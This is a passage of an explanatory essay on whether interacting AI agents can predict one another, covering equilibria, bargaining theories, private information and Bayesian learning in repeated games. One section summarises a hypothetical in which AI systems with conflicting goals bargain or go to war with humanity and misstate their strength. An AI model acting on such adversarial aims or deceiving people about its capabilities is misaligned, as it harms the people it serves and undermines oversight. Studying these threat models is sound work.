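# Can interacting AI agents that model one another be predicted?

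## What does it mean to predict agents that are predicting each other?

Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies situations in which each party's result depends on everyone's choices. Forecasting these situations is circular in a way that most other forecasting is not, because each party's forecast is part of what the others have to forecast. A storm does not change course because a meteorologist expects it to reach the coast, but a bidder at an auction may well change their bid after guessing what a rival expects, while the rival is also guessing about the bidder.

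The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, thought this circle made economic forecasting impossible. He argued in 1928 that any forecast published with authority would change the economy it described and so invalidate itself. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that a prediction can make itself either less or more likely to come true. If a navigation service announces that a road is empty, drivers fill it. If a video platform predicts that a visitor will like a clip and so displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to click on it.

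The question has become practical because AI agents now act for people in such situations. An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that takes a general instruction, then plans and carries out the steps by itself. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, consider agents that shop, set prices and bargain for their owners, and ask how far economists' models of people will apply to them. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, say that groups of agents were still rare but were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to military commanders. They point out that developers build and test these systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. For example, when coding agents from two developers edit one shared project, each has to guess what the other is about to change,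 and quite possibly nobody has ever tested the two together. Researchers have begun to run experiments on such encounters, using concepts much older than AI agents.

### Three small games

In game theory, a game has players, a set of choices for each player, and a payoff to every player for every combination of choices. *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) defines it in nearly these words. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, so a generous player's payoffs already reflect their generosity.

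In matching pennies, two players, Even and Odd, each lay down a coin at the same time. Even wins if the coins match, and Odd wins if they differ. Each cell of the table gives Even's payoff first.

| | Odd: heads | Odd: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even: heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Even: tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A player's best response is the choice that does best given what that player expects the others to do. If Odd expects heads, Odd's best response is tails. Even's best response to tails is tails, to which Odd's best response is heads, and so on without end. A player who can predict the opponent wins every time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that players can make their choices unpredictable, even to themselves, by adopting a mixed strategy, which picks among the actions at random with fixed probabilities. If both players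 show heads half the time, each has an average payoff of zero and neither can do better by changing alone. A set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others is a Nash equilibrium, and John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and choices has at least one if players may randomise. In matching pennies, the theory therefore gives the exact probabilities of heads and tails but can't predict which one a player will show next.

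The prisoner's dilemma is at the other extreme. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented it in 1950 for a talk to psychologists at Stanford, according to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). Two suspects sit in separate rooms, and each can cooperate with the other by keeping silent or defect by informing.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
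| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a payoff of 3 instead of 2 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player who cares only about these payoffs doesn't need to predict what the other will do, and an observer who trusts the payoff table can predict that both will defect. Mutual defection is the game's only equilibrium, though both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

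The certainty disappears once the same two players expect to meet again. A strategy in a repeated game specifies what a player will do after every possible history. One such strategy is to cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. Let δ be the chance that another round follows the present one. Against this strategy, steady cooperation earns 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, or 2/(1 − δ). Defecting at once earns 3 now and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good whenever δ is one half or more. But two players who both plan to defect in every round are also best-responding to each other, whatever δ is. When δ is at least one half, the game therefore has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate and another in which both always defect, and an observer cannot tell from the payoffs alone which to expect.

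Chicken has this trouble even in a single round. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best to swerve if the other will go straight (1 rather than 0), and to go straight if the other will swerve (4 rather than 3). So there are two equilibria in pure strategies (those without randomising): A swerves and B goes straight, or the reverse. There is also a mixed equilibrium. If the other driver swerves with probability q, swerving gives an average payoff of 3q + 1(1 − q), or 1 + 2q, and going straight gives 4q. These are equal when q is one half. So if each driver swerves half the time, neither can gain by changing, and both go straight in a quarter of encounters (½ × ½). The average payoff is then 2 each. Both would get 3 if both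 swerved, but a driver who expected the other to swerve would go straight to get 4.

Game theorists use the term "equilibrium selection" for the question of which equilibrium the players end up in. Suppose A and B are each confident that the other will swerve. Each drives straight, which is the best response to that forecast, and they crash. This is a failure of coordination, or miscoordination, because the two forecasts fit different equilibria of the game.

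Chicken also shows how a small change in one driver's prediction can change the outcome. A driver who puts the chance of the other swerving at 51 percent should go straight, but at 49 percent the same driver should swerve. Hadfield and Koh warn that even slight differences between how people and AI agents behave can be magnified in equilibrium, and this is one way that could happen.

### When a published forecast can still come true

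In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon gave a mathematical answer to Morgenstern's pessimism. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a simple version of it. Publishing a forecast ŷ of some quantity between 0 and 1, such as a candidate's share of the vote, leads to an outcome R(ŷ), and the forecast comes true if ŷ = R(ŷ). Plotted inside a square, the curve of outcome against forecast runs from the left edge to the right edge. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, so at least one public forecast will come true even though everybody reacts to it.

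Matching pennies violates the condition about jumps. Suppose someone publishes the probability that Even will show heads. If the figure is above one half, Odd will choose tails, and Even, anticipating this, will also choose tails, so heads never appears. If it is below one half, the same reasoning leads Even to always show heads. Only a figure of one half gives neither player a reason to act against it, though it gives them no reason to conform to it either. John Harsanyi, in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues held on Nash's work, observed that a player facing a mixed equilibrium has infinitely many best replies, which makes such equilibria potentially unstable. He addressed this by supposing that everyone's payoffs fluctuate slightly at random. Each player then almost always has a single best choice, which looks random only to someone who cannot see the fluctuations.

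A Nash equilibrium is thus a forecast that one could announce to all the players without giving any of them a reason to depart from it alone. This property is only modestly useful, since Chicken has three such forecasts and they differ in how many people get hurt. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) finds a similar limit in social prediction generally. Forecasters can always efficiently find predictions that influence events and remain calibrated, meaning that events given a 30 percent chance happen about 30 percent of the time, but such predictions are not always desirable. For example, the forecast "One meeting in four will end in a crash" could be perfectly calibrated and keep coming true partly because the drivers believe it.

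### What one can forecast, and who is forecasting

Nash's doctoral thesis gives two accounts of what an equilibrium predicts. In the account that became standard, it is the "rational" prediction for a single play between players who know the whole game. Nash called this "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation", as Kuhn and colleagues report. His "mass action" account assumes much less. Members of large populations meet repeatedly at random, and they need not understand the game as long as they learn from experience which choices work well. If the frequencies of the choices settle down, they form an equilibrium. On this account, the one half in Chicken may mean that half the drivers always swerve and the rest never do, rather than that each driver randomises.

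How well the drivers can be predicted depends on what is being forecast. In the mixed equilibrium, nobody can say what a driver will do at the next meeting, but the probability of each action is known exactly. The average over many meetings is more predictable. In 10,000 independent meetings there will be about 2,500 crashes, and the count will fall between 2,400 and 2,600 roughly 98 times in 100. That forecast is useful to an insurer but not much use to a passenger. It depends on the meetings being independent, because a change that affected all the drivers at once would shift the whole count. The worst case can be predicted without any theory of the other driver, because swerving guarantees a payoff of at least 1 and going straight guarantees only 0, even if the other driver is a fool or an unfamiliar machine.

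The mass action account also depends on how agents change their choices. Jörgen Weibull showed at the same seminar that if the members of a population tend to move towards choices with higher payoffs, including choices nobody is using yet, the population can settle only at an equilibrium. If they only imitate each other, a population that starts with everyone making the same choice will never change, even if an untried alternative would be better. A forecaster who wants to predict the averages therefore needs to know how the agents adapt as well as what they want.

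It also matters whether the forecaster is one of the players, because a player forecasts in order to act, and the opponent is trying to guess that forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a player's uncertainty about what the others will do from uncertainty about what they are thinking. Neither of Nash's accounts explains how two particular players would form correct expectations of each other, and impossibility theorems limit how far learning can produce them.

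An outside observer, such as a regulator or a market analyst, has an easier task in one respect, because a forecast kept private does not affect the game. Once the forecast is published, the agents can react to it. But past play may not reveal the agents' strategies. Two agents that cooperate in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma may both be unconditional cooperators, or both may be set to retaliate forever after one defection. The record of play would be the same in either case until one of them defected, perhaps by mistake.

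The developer of one of the agents can rerun it, inspect its instructions and change it, which an observer of human bargaining cannot do with the people involved. This advantage is limited. Hadfield and Koh stress that developers cannot be sure what their own agents are optimising, and a developer usually knows far less about the other side's agent. The developer is also, in a sense, a player. Hadfield and Koh sketch a two-stage game in which people first choose their agents' preferences and the agents then bargain, so each developer's design depends on a forecast of the rival's design.

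### Forecasting and steering

Forecasting an outcome means saying what will happen, and steering it means changing what will happen. Either is possible without the other. Astronomers can forecast eclipses but can't change them, and a homeowner can steer burglars away by locking the door without predicting who will come or when.

The same holds inside a game. Suppose that somebody can reliably impose a fine of more than 1 on each defection in the prisoner's dilemma above. Cooperating is now the better choice whatever the other player does, and whoever sets the fine doesn't need to know what the players expect of each other. In Chicken, a traffic light can tell one driver at random to stop and the other to go. Each driver does best to obey the light if they expect the other to obey it. Crashes stop and the average payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, although it is as hard as before to predict who will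 swerve next. Whoever installs the light still has to predict that drivers will see that obeying it is in their interest, but that is a far weaker forecast than one of their individual choices.

Forecasters can also steer people's behaviour to look accurate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the error of a deployed predictive model into its error on people's present behaviour and the change in error caused by people's reaction to the model. A platform can reduce the first by learning what its users like, and the second by pushing them towards habits that are easier to predict. An outsider therefore cannot tell from a good score alone whether the platform understood its users or changed them.

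A developer who controls only one of the two agents can also influence the outcome. An agent built always to swerve will never crash, and we can know this without predicting what its opponents will do. Once opponents find out, though, they will go straight every time, collecting 4 from each encounter while the agent's owner collects 1. An agent built always to go straight collects the 4 itself, unless another developer builds the same kind of agent, in which case the two will crash when they meet.

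## If the agents are rational, does bargaining theory say what they will agree on?

If sound reasoning always led both agents in a game of Chicken to the same forecast, their two developers would have little to fear. But game theorists call a player rational if it chooses whatever does best on average given its beliefs. This is a modest requirement, since the beliefs can be wrong.

### What rationality alone rules out

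Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently asked what players can infer about each other from the payoffs and from everyone's rationality. Bernheim assumes that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The players can then delete every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about what the others will do. Next they delete every strategy that is a best response only if someone else might play a deleted strategy, and they repeat this step until no more can be deleted. The remaining strategies are called "rationalizable."

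Sometimes the agents' rationality, and their knowledge of each other's, is enough for an exact forecast. Suppose that each of two sellers does best to charge $10 plus half the price it expects from the other, and that neither can charge more than $100. A rational seller will charge between $10 and $60, whatever it expects. If it knows that its rival is rational too, it will charge between $15 and $40. Another round of the same reasoning narrows the range to between $17.50 and $30, and further rounds bring it ever closer to $20. Bernheim proved that this reasoning leaves a single outcome in any two-player game where a change in what a player expects the other to do always changes that player's best response by a smaller amount.

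Many games do not have this property. The table below is adapted from an example of Bernheim's, with A's payoff first.

| | B: left | B: centre | B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **A: middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **A: bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The only Nash equilibrium is middle and centre, where each player gets 3. But A can also justify playing top by expecting B to play right. B would play right if B expected A to play bottom, A would play bottom if A expected B to play left, and B would play left if B expected A to play top, which completes the loop. All these beliefs are consistent with both players being rational, so an observer who assumes only rationality cannot exclude any of the nine cells. Bernheim adds that if A and B played only the four corners and outguessed each other equally often, each would average 3.5, so both might prefer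 to avoid the equilibrium.

Bernheim concludes that Nash play comes from restrictions on what people expect, and that these restrictions may or may not be plausible in a particular game. A rational player can work out an opponent's choice by imagining itself in the opponent's place only if the opponent has a single rational choice.

Pearce found that in games with several moves, rationality can also exclude some Nash equilibria. Suppose A can offer B either $50 or $10 out of $100, and B threatens to refuse $10. If A believes the threat and offers $50, the result is a Nash equilibrium, because $50 is A's best response to the threat and B never has to carry it out. But if A offered $10 anyway, B would take it if B cared only about money, so a rational A has no reason to believe the threat.

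### What the players would have to know

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) examines what players need to know, in addition to being rational, for their choices to form an equilibrium. In the simplest case, every player is rational and already knows what the others will do, so their choices form an equilibrium by definition. This assumes that the forecasting problem is already solved.

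Their theorem for two players requires less. Each player has a conjecture, which is a set of probabilities for what the other will do. If both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose one player, Colin, thinks the other, Rowena, might choose a certain action. He knows her payoffs, knows that she is rational and knows what she expects from him, so the action must be a best response to what she expects. By the same reasoning, every action she thinks he might choose is a best response to what he expects from her. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

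The theorem explains how two rational drivers in Chicken who know the payoffs and each other's rationality can still crash because each expects the other to swerve. Neither can have known the other's forecast. If A had known that B expected A to swerve, A would have known that B would go straight. Drivers who do know each other's forecasts can also crash, though. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver can know that the other expects them to swerve with probability one half, and both may still go straight.

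With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger also require that the conjectures be common knowledge and that the players have a common prior, which means that their probabilities differ only because their information differs. Agents that different developers have trained on different data may well not have a common prior. *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory* ends by expressing dissatisfaction with such justifications of Nash equilibrium, partly because of doubts about the common prior. Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, and players can also reach an equilibrium by accident without knowing much. But an observer who wants to rely on the theorem needs some independent reason to think that the agents know each other's forecasts.

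### A hundred dollars to divide

In the Nash demand game, two players simultaneously demand a share of $100. If the demands add up to $100 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. *Why the need for a Bargaining Solution?* (2010) points out that every division adding up to exactly $100 is a Nash equilibrium. For example, if one player demands $75, the other's best response is to demand $25, and vice versa. It is also an equilibrium for both players to demand the whole $100, because neither would get anything by lowering only their own demand. Rationalizability doesn't rule out any demand up to $100, since each is a best response to a player who demands the rest.

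In some equilibria of this game, bargaining regularly fails. Suppose that each player demands $40 with probability two thirds and $60 with probability one third. A demand for $40 always succeeds. A demand for $60 succeeds two thirds of the time, so it also earns $40 on average, and no other demand does better. In one meeting out of nine, both players demand $60 and get nothing. In four out of nine, both demand $40 and leave $20 unclaimed.

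Most readers will find $50 each the obvious answer. Bernheim accepts that an obvious answer can bring expectations together, but he argues that whether it does depends on psychology. He borrows an example from Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied how people coordinate without communicating, in which two people have to meet in New York City but have not agreed where. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station and two tourists to the Empire State Building, but a native who has to meet a tourist, when each knows the other's habits, has no obvious place to go. Two copies of one company's agent may find the same answer obvious, as two natives do, but agents from rival companies could easily have no obvious answer, like the native and the tourist.

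Repeating a game usually adds equilibria. If a player responds as well as possible, the others can hold that player's average payoff down only to a certain minimum. According to the folk theorem, the main result here, any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than their minimum is the result of some equilibrium, provided that the players give enough weight to future rounds.

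In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, the minimum is 1, which a player can always guarantee by defecting. Suppose that A cooperates in every round while B defects in every third round, and that both will defect forever if either departs from this pattern. A averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, and B averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33. A has reason to accept this because the alternative is an average of 1. Other patterns give equilibria in which A averages anything from 1 to 2.5, so an observer can predict only a range from the payoff table when the game is repeated.

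### Theories that name one outcome

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set out to find how much each of two bargainers should expect to get. He assumed that they are highly rational, that they are equally skilled and that each has full knowledge of the other's preferences. He described a bargaining problem by the pairs of payoffs that the two could reach by agreement, including agreements to toss a coin, and by the disagreement point, which is what each gets if bargaining fails. He then did not model the haggling at all, but listed conditions, or axioms, that a reasonable agreement should satisfy:

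- **Efficiency:** The players do not settle on one agreement if another would be better for both.
- **Symmetry:** If the problem looks the same from both sides, the players get equal payoffs.
- **Independence of scale:** Measuring a player's payoffs in different units does not change the agreement.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** If the players would choose a certain agreement, they would still choose it after some of the other options disappeared.

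The only rule that satisfies all four conditions is to choose the agreement that maximizes the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

To see why, we can set the disagreement point at zero and choose the units so that the agreement with the largest product of payoffs is (1, 1). No possible agreement can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because some lottery between that agreement and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. So all the options fit inside a larger, symmetrical set whose payoffs never add up to more than 2. In that set, efficiency and symmetry require the players to choose (1, 1). By the independence of irrelevant alternatives, they still choose (1, 1) when the extra options are removed.

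In Nash's example of a barter, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By the payoffs that Nash assigns to these goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, a product of 60. If Bill also gave Jack his box, the gains would be 8 and 6, and the product would drop to 48. Doubling all of Jack's figures would not change which trade has the largest product, so the gains of 12 and 5 do not mean that Bill got the better deal.

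Rachmilevitch writes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that efficiency, symmetry and independence of scale are widely accepted, but that the independence of irrelevant alternatives has been criticized. Suppose, for example, that Carol and Dave can agree on payoffs of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.75, 0.75), or on any lottery among these, and that both get zero if they disagree. Nash's rule gives each of them 0.75. Now suppose that (1, 0.7) replaces (0.75, 0.75). Whatever Carol gets, the most that Dave could get alongside it is at least as high as before, and usually higher. Yet Nash's rule now picks (1, 0.7), so the improvement in Dave's prospects lowers his payoff from 0.75 to 0.7.

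*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaced the independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity, which requires that a player never lose from an improvement of this kind. It proved that the resulting four axioms also lead to a unique solution, but a different one from Nash's. Each player gets the same fraction of the largest gain that player could have hoped for, and that fraction is as large as possible. Dave's payoff then rises from 0.75 to about 0.77. No solution satisfies both monotonicity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives along with the other three axioms.

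Axioms describe the agreement but not how the players reach it, so Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1950) also derives the solution from a model of the negotiation. In the 1953 version, each player demands an amount while slightly unsure how much there is to divide. Suppose that A is demanding about $75 and B about $25. Demanding one more dollar would add 4 percent to B's payoff but only 1.3 percent to A's, while adding the same risk that the demands are incompatible. So B has reason to demand more and A to demand less until each demands $50. As the uncertainty shrinks to zero, the only remaining equilibria with agreement are close to Nash's solution. But the argument again relies on an assumption about the players' beliefs, in this case that both see the uncertainty the same way.

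In 1982, the economist Ariel Rubinstein modelled the bargaining process itself. One player proposes a division, and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-offer in the next round, with no limit on the number of rounds. A dollar in the next round is worth only δ₁ dollars now to player 1 and δ₂ dollars now to player 2, where both discount factors are below one.

Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 1 has to offer just enough to make waiting pointless, so 1 − x = δ₂y. In the same way, 1 − y = δ₁x. Solving the two equations gives the formula in MIT's *Lecture 15* (2005):

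x = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.1/0.19, or about 0.526, and the other player accepts the remaining 0.474 at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome if the players ignore threats that nobody would have reason to carry out, such as B's threat to refuse the $10.

The exact figure depends on details that an outside observer may not know. If player 2's discount factor is 0.8 instead of 0.9, player 1's share rises to 0.714. If player 2 places no value on money received a round later (δ₂ = 0), player 1 takes everything. The model also assumes that neither player can make a binding demand in advance, which would make it a different game.

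### Two reasonable agents, one failed bargain

Each of these theories selects a single outcome, but they do not all select the same one. Suppose Alice and Bob must divide one unit of a resource, and both get zero if they fail to agree. Alice's utility is her share, x. Bob's utility is the square root of his share, √(1 − x), which makes him risk-averse. He would be as happy with a quarter of the resource for certain as with an even chance of getting all of it.

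Nash's solution maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so Alice gets two thirds, or 0.667. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires their utilities to be equal, because each can get a utility of at most 1. Solving x = √(1 − x) gives Alice 0.618. Rubinstein's model, with both discount factors at 0.9, gives her about 0.70 if she proposes first and 0.63 if Bob does. Both figures approach Nash's 0.667 as the discount factors approach one.

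Suppose each demands a share without knowing which theory the other uses. If Alice demands 0.667 by Nash's solution and Bob demands 0.382 by Kalai and Smorodinsky's, the demands total about 1.05, so both get nothing. Neither has made a mistake in reasoning, and each could defend their demand with a published theorem. The table shows the shares for each combination of theories, with Alice's first.

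| | Bob demands by Nash | Bob demands by Kalai-Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice demands by Nash** | 0.667, 0.333 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice demands by Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0.618, 0.333 | 0.618, 0.382 |

Choosing a theory of bargaining is now a game much like Chicken. It has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, Alice and Bob use the same theory. Alice prefers the one where they use Nash's solution, and Bob prefers the other. A theory of how to choose between theories would help only if they both used it.

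Rational agents could avoid the clash in this example by making lower demands. Alice gives up only about 0.05 by demanding 0.618 instead of 0.667, but she gets nothing if the demands clash. She should therefore demand 0.667 only if she is at least 93 percent sure (0.618/0.667) that Bob is using Nash's solution. If Bob is similarly cautious, he will demand 0.333, and about 5 percent of the resource will go unclaimed. To predict the outcome, an observer who knew both utility functions exactly would still have to know how confident each agent was about the other's method. Alice's developer could perhaps find out which method Alice uses, but that would leave Bob's unknown.

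### When the agents do not know each other's payoffs

Alice and Bob knew each other's preferences, but real bargainers usually have private information, which is anything relevant that only one side knows. The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why states go to war when fighting destroys things they could have divided. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to hypothetical AI systems with human-level power and goals that conflict with ours.

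The model has two sides and a pot of resources, say 100. Suppose side A would win a war with probability 0.6 and the war would cost each side 10. On average, A would end the war with 50 and B with 30. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than fighting. This range widens as the costs of war rise, so it is puzzling that anyone ever fights.

Private information is one explanation. If A has good reason to think it would win with probability 0.8, but B thinks the probability is 0.5, A will hold out for at least 70 and B will offer at most 60. A could tell B about its hidden strength, but a weak A would have the same reason to claim to be strong, so B can't just take A's word. Goldstein expects this problem to be severe between AIs and people, because AI systems' capabilities are hard to measure and their workings are hard to interpret.

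War can also break out when both sides know everything, if they cannot bind themselves to a settlement. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 this year to 0.9 next year. Next year A will accept no less than 80, which leaves B with at most 20. B can expect 30 by fighting now, so B does better to attack unless A can bind itself not to reopen the settlement. Goldstein argues that rapid jumps in AI capabilities could cause such power shifts. AI Safety Book's *Conflict* lists another cause of war, indivisible issues, where the parties are fighting over something they cannot split. Nash's coin toss can get around this if the loser can be trusted to accept the result.

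Private information can also prevent an ordinary sale. Suppose a buyer and a seller each know only their own value for an item, and it is uncertain in advance whether the buyer values it more. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer does value it more, if participation is voluntary, there is no outside money, and both sides will misstate their values when that benefits them.

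Getting a buyer and a seller to state their true values is expensive. For example, suppose the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's stated value. Neither can then get a better price by lying. But each of them collects the whole gain from the trade, so a third party has to contribute an amount equal to that gain.

Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer's value is higher in half of all cases, so an ideal procedure would lead to a sale half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that the best feasible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, which happens in 9/32 of cases, or about 28 percent. The lost sales are those with the smallest gains, so the procedure still achieves 27/32, or about 84 percent, of the gains possible with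 full information.

A simple auction can reach this limit. The buyer and seller each submit a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this auction in which a buyer with value v bids ⅔v + 1/12 and a seller with cost c asks for ⅔c + 1/4. If the item is worth 0.7 to the buyer and 0.5 to the seller, the buyer bids 0.55 and the seller asks for 0.583, so they don't trade, although both would have gained from trading at 0.6.

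The same auction has other equilibria, so a forecaster who knew the range of possible values and predicted that 28 percent of such meetings would end in a sale could be wrong. In one of these equilibria, buyers bid 0.5 if the item is worth at least that much to them and 0 otherwise, while sellers ask for 0.5 if it is worth no more than that to them and 1 otherwise. Equal prices count as a deal, so a sale takes place in 25 percent of meetings. In another, every buyer bids 0 and every seller asks for 1, so nothing is sold.

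## Can rational agents learn to predict each other?

The buyers and sellers in that auction met only once, so each had to rely on what they already believed about the other side. Agents that deal with each other every day can also learn from experience. For example, two pricing agents can each watch what the other charges and revise their forecasts. Since the early 1990s, game theorists have argued about whether rational players who learn this way will come to predict each other correctly. If they do, experience could lead them to an equilibrium they did not expect at the start.

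### A grain of truth

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a hopeful answer in 1993. In their model, the players repeat the same game forever and see every action. Each player knows their own payoffs and starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each strategy that the others might be following. After every round, the players revise these probabilities by Bayes' rule, giving more weight to strategies that made the observed actions likely. Each player then does whatever is best in the long run given these beliefs. The players do not need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

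Kalai and Lehrer proved that rational players learn to predict each other if their priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player assigns positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow. With probability one, the players' forecasts of future play eventually become as accurate as one likes. Their play also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than a tiny amount, ε, by changing strategy alone.

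A simple case shows how A can learn to predict B even if A's prior gives B's true strategy only a small probability. Suppose that probability is 1/1000 and B's strategy never randomizes. The probability that A's prior gives to B's whole sequence of actions can then never fall below 1/1000, because the true strategy alone contributes that much. This probability is also the product of the probabilities that A gave to B's action in each round. If A gave B's actual action a probability of one half or less in ten rounds, the product would be at most 1/1024, which is too low. So A can be that badly wrong in at most nine rounds, however long the game lasts. The argument does not limit how late those rounds can come.

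The difficulty is finding priors that contain a grain of truth for all the players at once. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) give a case where this is easy in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*: the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a short list of strategies. One strategy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Each of the others does the same, except that it starts defecting forever at a certain round even if the other player has always cooperated.

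With the payoffs from the first section and a δ above one half, if A is sure that B will first defect in round 20, A does best to first defect in round 19, and that strategy is also on the list. Whatever A believes about which of these strategies B is using, A's best plan is either to cooperate until some round and then defect, or never to defect first. So if both players' priors cover the whole list, each player's best response is a strategy the other considers possible. The two will either cooperate forever or both defect forever from some round on.

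This no longer holds if the list also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Suppose both players have just defected and A thinks B is probably playing tit-for-tat. A might do best to cooperate once, losing 1 in this round, to restore cooperation and earn 2 instead of 1 in every later round. No strategy on the list would do this, since the original ones never cooperate again after the other player defects, and tit-for-tat waits for the other player to cooperate first. A's best response is therefore not on the list, so B may have no grain of truth about A.

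### Why the true strategy is so often missing

Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that players cannot avoid the problem by putting every possible strategy on the list, because an infinite game has uncountably many strategies and no prior can give each of them a positive probability. At the other extreme, each player could be certain from the start that the other will follow a particular equilibrium strategy. These beliefs are correct if both players hold them, but then the players have nothing to learn, and how they settled on the same equilibrium remains unexplained.

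John Nachbar showed in 1997 and 2005 how hard it is to find anything in between. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) describes the result as a contradiction between two requirements: players need a grain of truth, and they must respond optimally after every possible history, including histories that never occur. But the strategies that players can learn to predict often do not overlap with the strategies that are optimal for them.

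In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, Foster and Young illustrate the problem with players who each believe that the other is tossing a biased coin. A simple version uses the matching pennies game from the first section. Even and Odd each start out treating every bias as equally likely. After seeing the other show k heads in n rounds, each estimates the chance of heads in the next round as (k + 1)/(n + 2). Even shows the side more likely to match, and Odd shows the side more likely to differ. A player whose estimate is exactly one half shows heads.

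| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Even** | H | H | H | T | T | T |
| **Odd** | H | T | T | T | T | T |

Just before round 6, Even thinks Odd will show heads with probability 2/7, and Odd thinks Even will show heads with probability 4/7, but both are certain to show tails. Each player responds perfectly to their beliefs by following a rule that shows heads for certain in some rounds and tails for certain in others. This rule does not behave like a biased coin, so neither player's prior contains a grain of truth, and collecting more data will not help. Foster and Young note that the overall frequency of heads does approach its equilibrium value when players learn in roughly this way. An outside observer would therefore see regular averages, even though the players' forecasts for the next round continue to fail.

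Even and Odd could each add the other's rule to their own list, but this would change their best responses, and the new ones might again be missing from the lists. Leike and colleagues remark that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two such agents cannot both meet this requirement when each one's environment consists mainly of the other.

### Matching pennies with uncertain prizes

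Foster and Young's theorem, published in 2001, does not require the players to use Bayes' rule or to have a particular kind of prior. They introduce it with a version of matching pennies played for snacks.

| | B: heads | B: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **A: heads** | B buys A an ice cream cone | A buys B a coke |
| **A: tails** | A buys B a bag of chips | B buys A a milkshake |

A still wants to match and B still wants to differ. They play once a day, and each knows their own tastes but not the other's. Suppose first that they care only about today's result.

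For ten days B has alternated between tails and heads, ending with heads. A therefore expects tails on day 11 and, being rational, will show tails for certain. But if B is a good forecaster, she will predict this and show heads, making A's forecast wrong. Any forecast confident enough to settle A's choice has the same problem, because it also makes A predictable to B, so the two players' forecasts cannot both be right. For both players to forecast well, at least one must be randomizing, and the other must know roughly with what probabilities.

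A rational player randomizes only if both choices are exactly equally good. Suppose the history leads B to think that A will show heads with probability 0.127. If B shows heads, she has a 0.127 chance of paying for a cone and a 0.873 chance of winning chips. If she shows tails, she has a 0.127 chance of winning a coke and a 0.873 chance of paying for a milkshake. She is indifferent only if

0.127 × (coke − paying for a cone) = 0.873 × (chips − paying for a milkshake),

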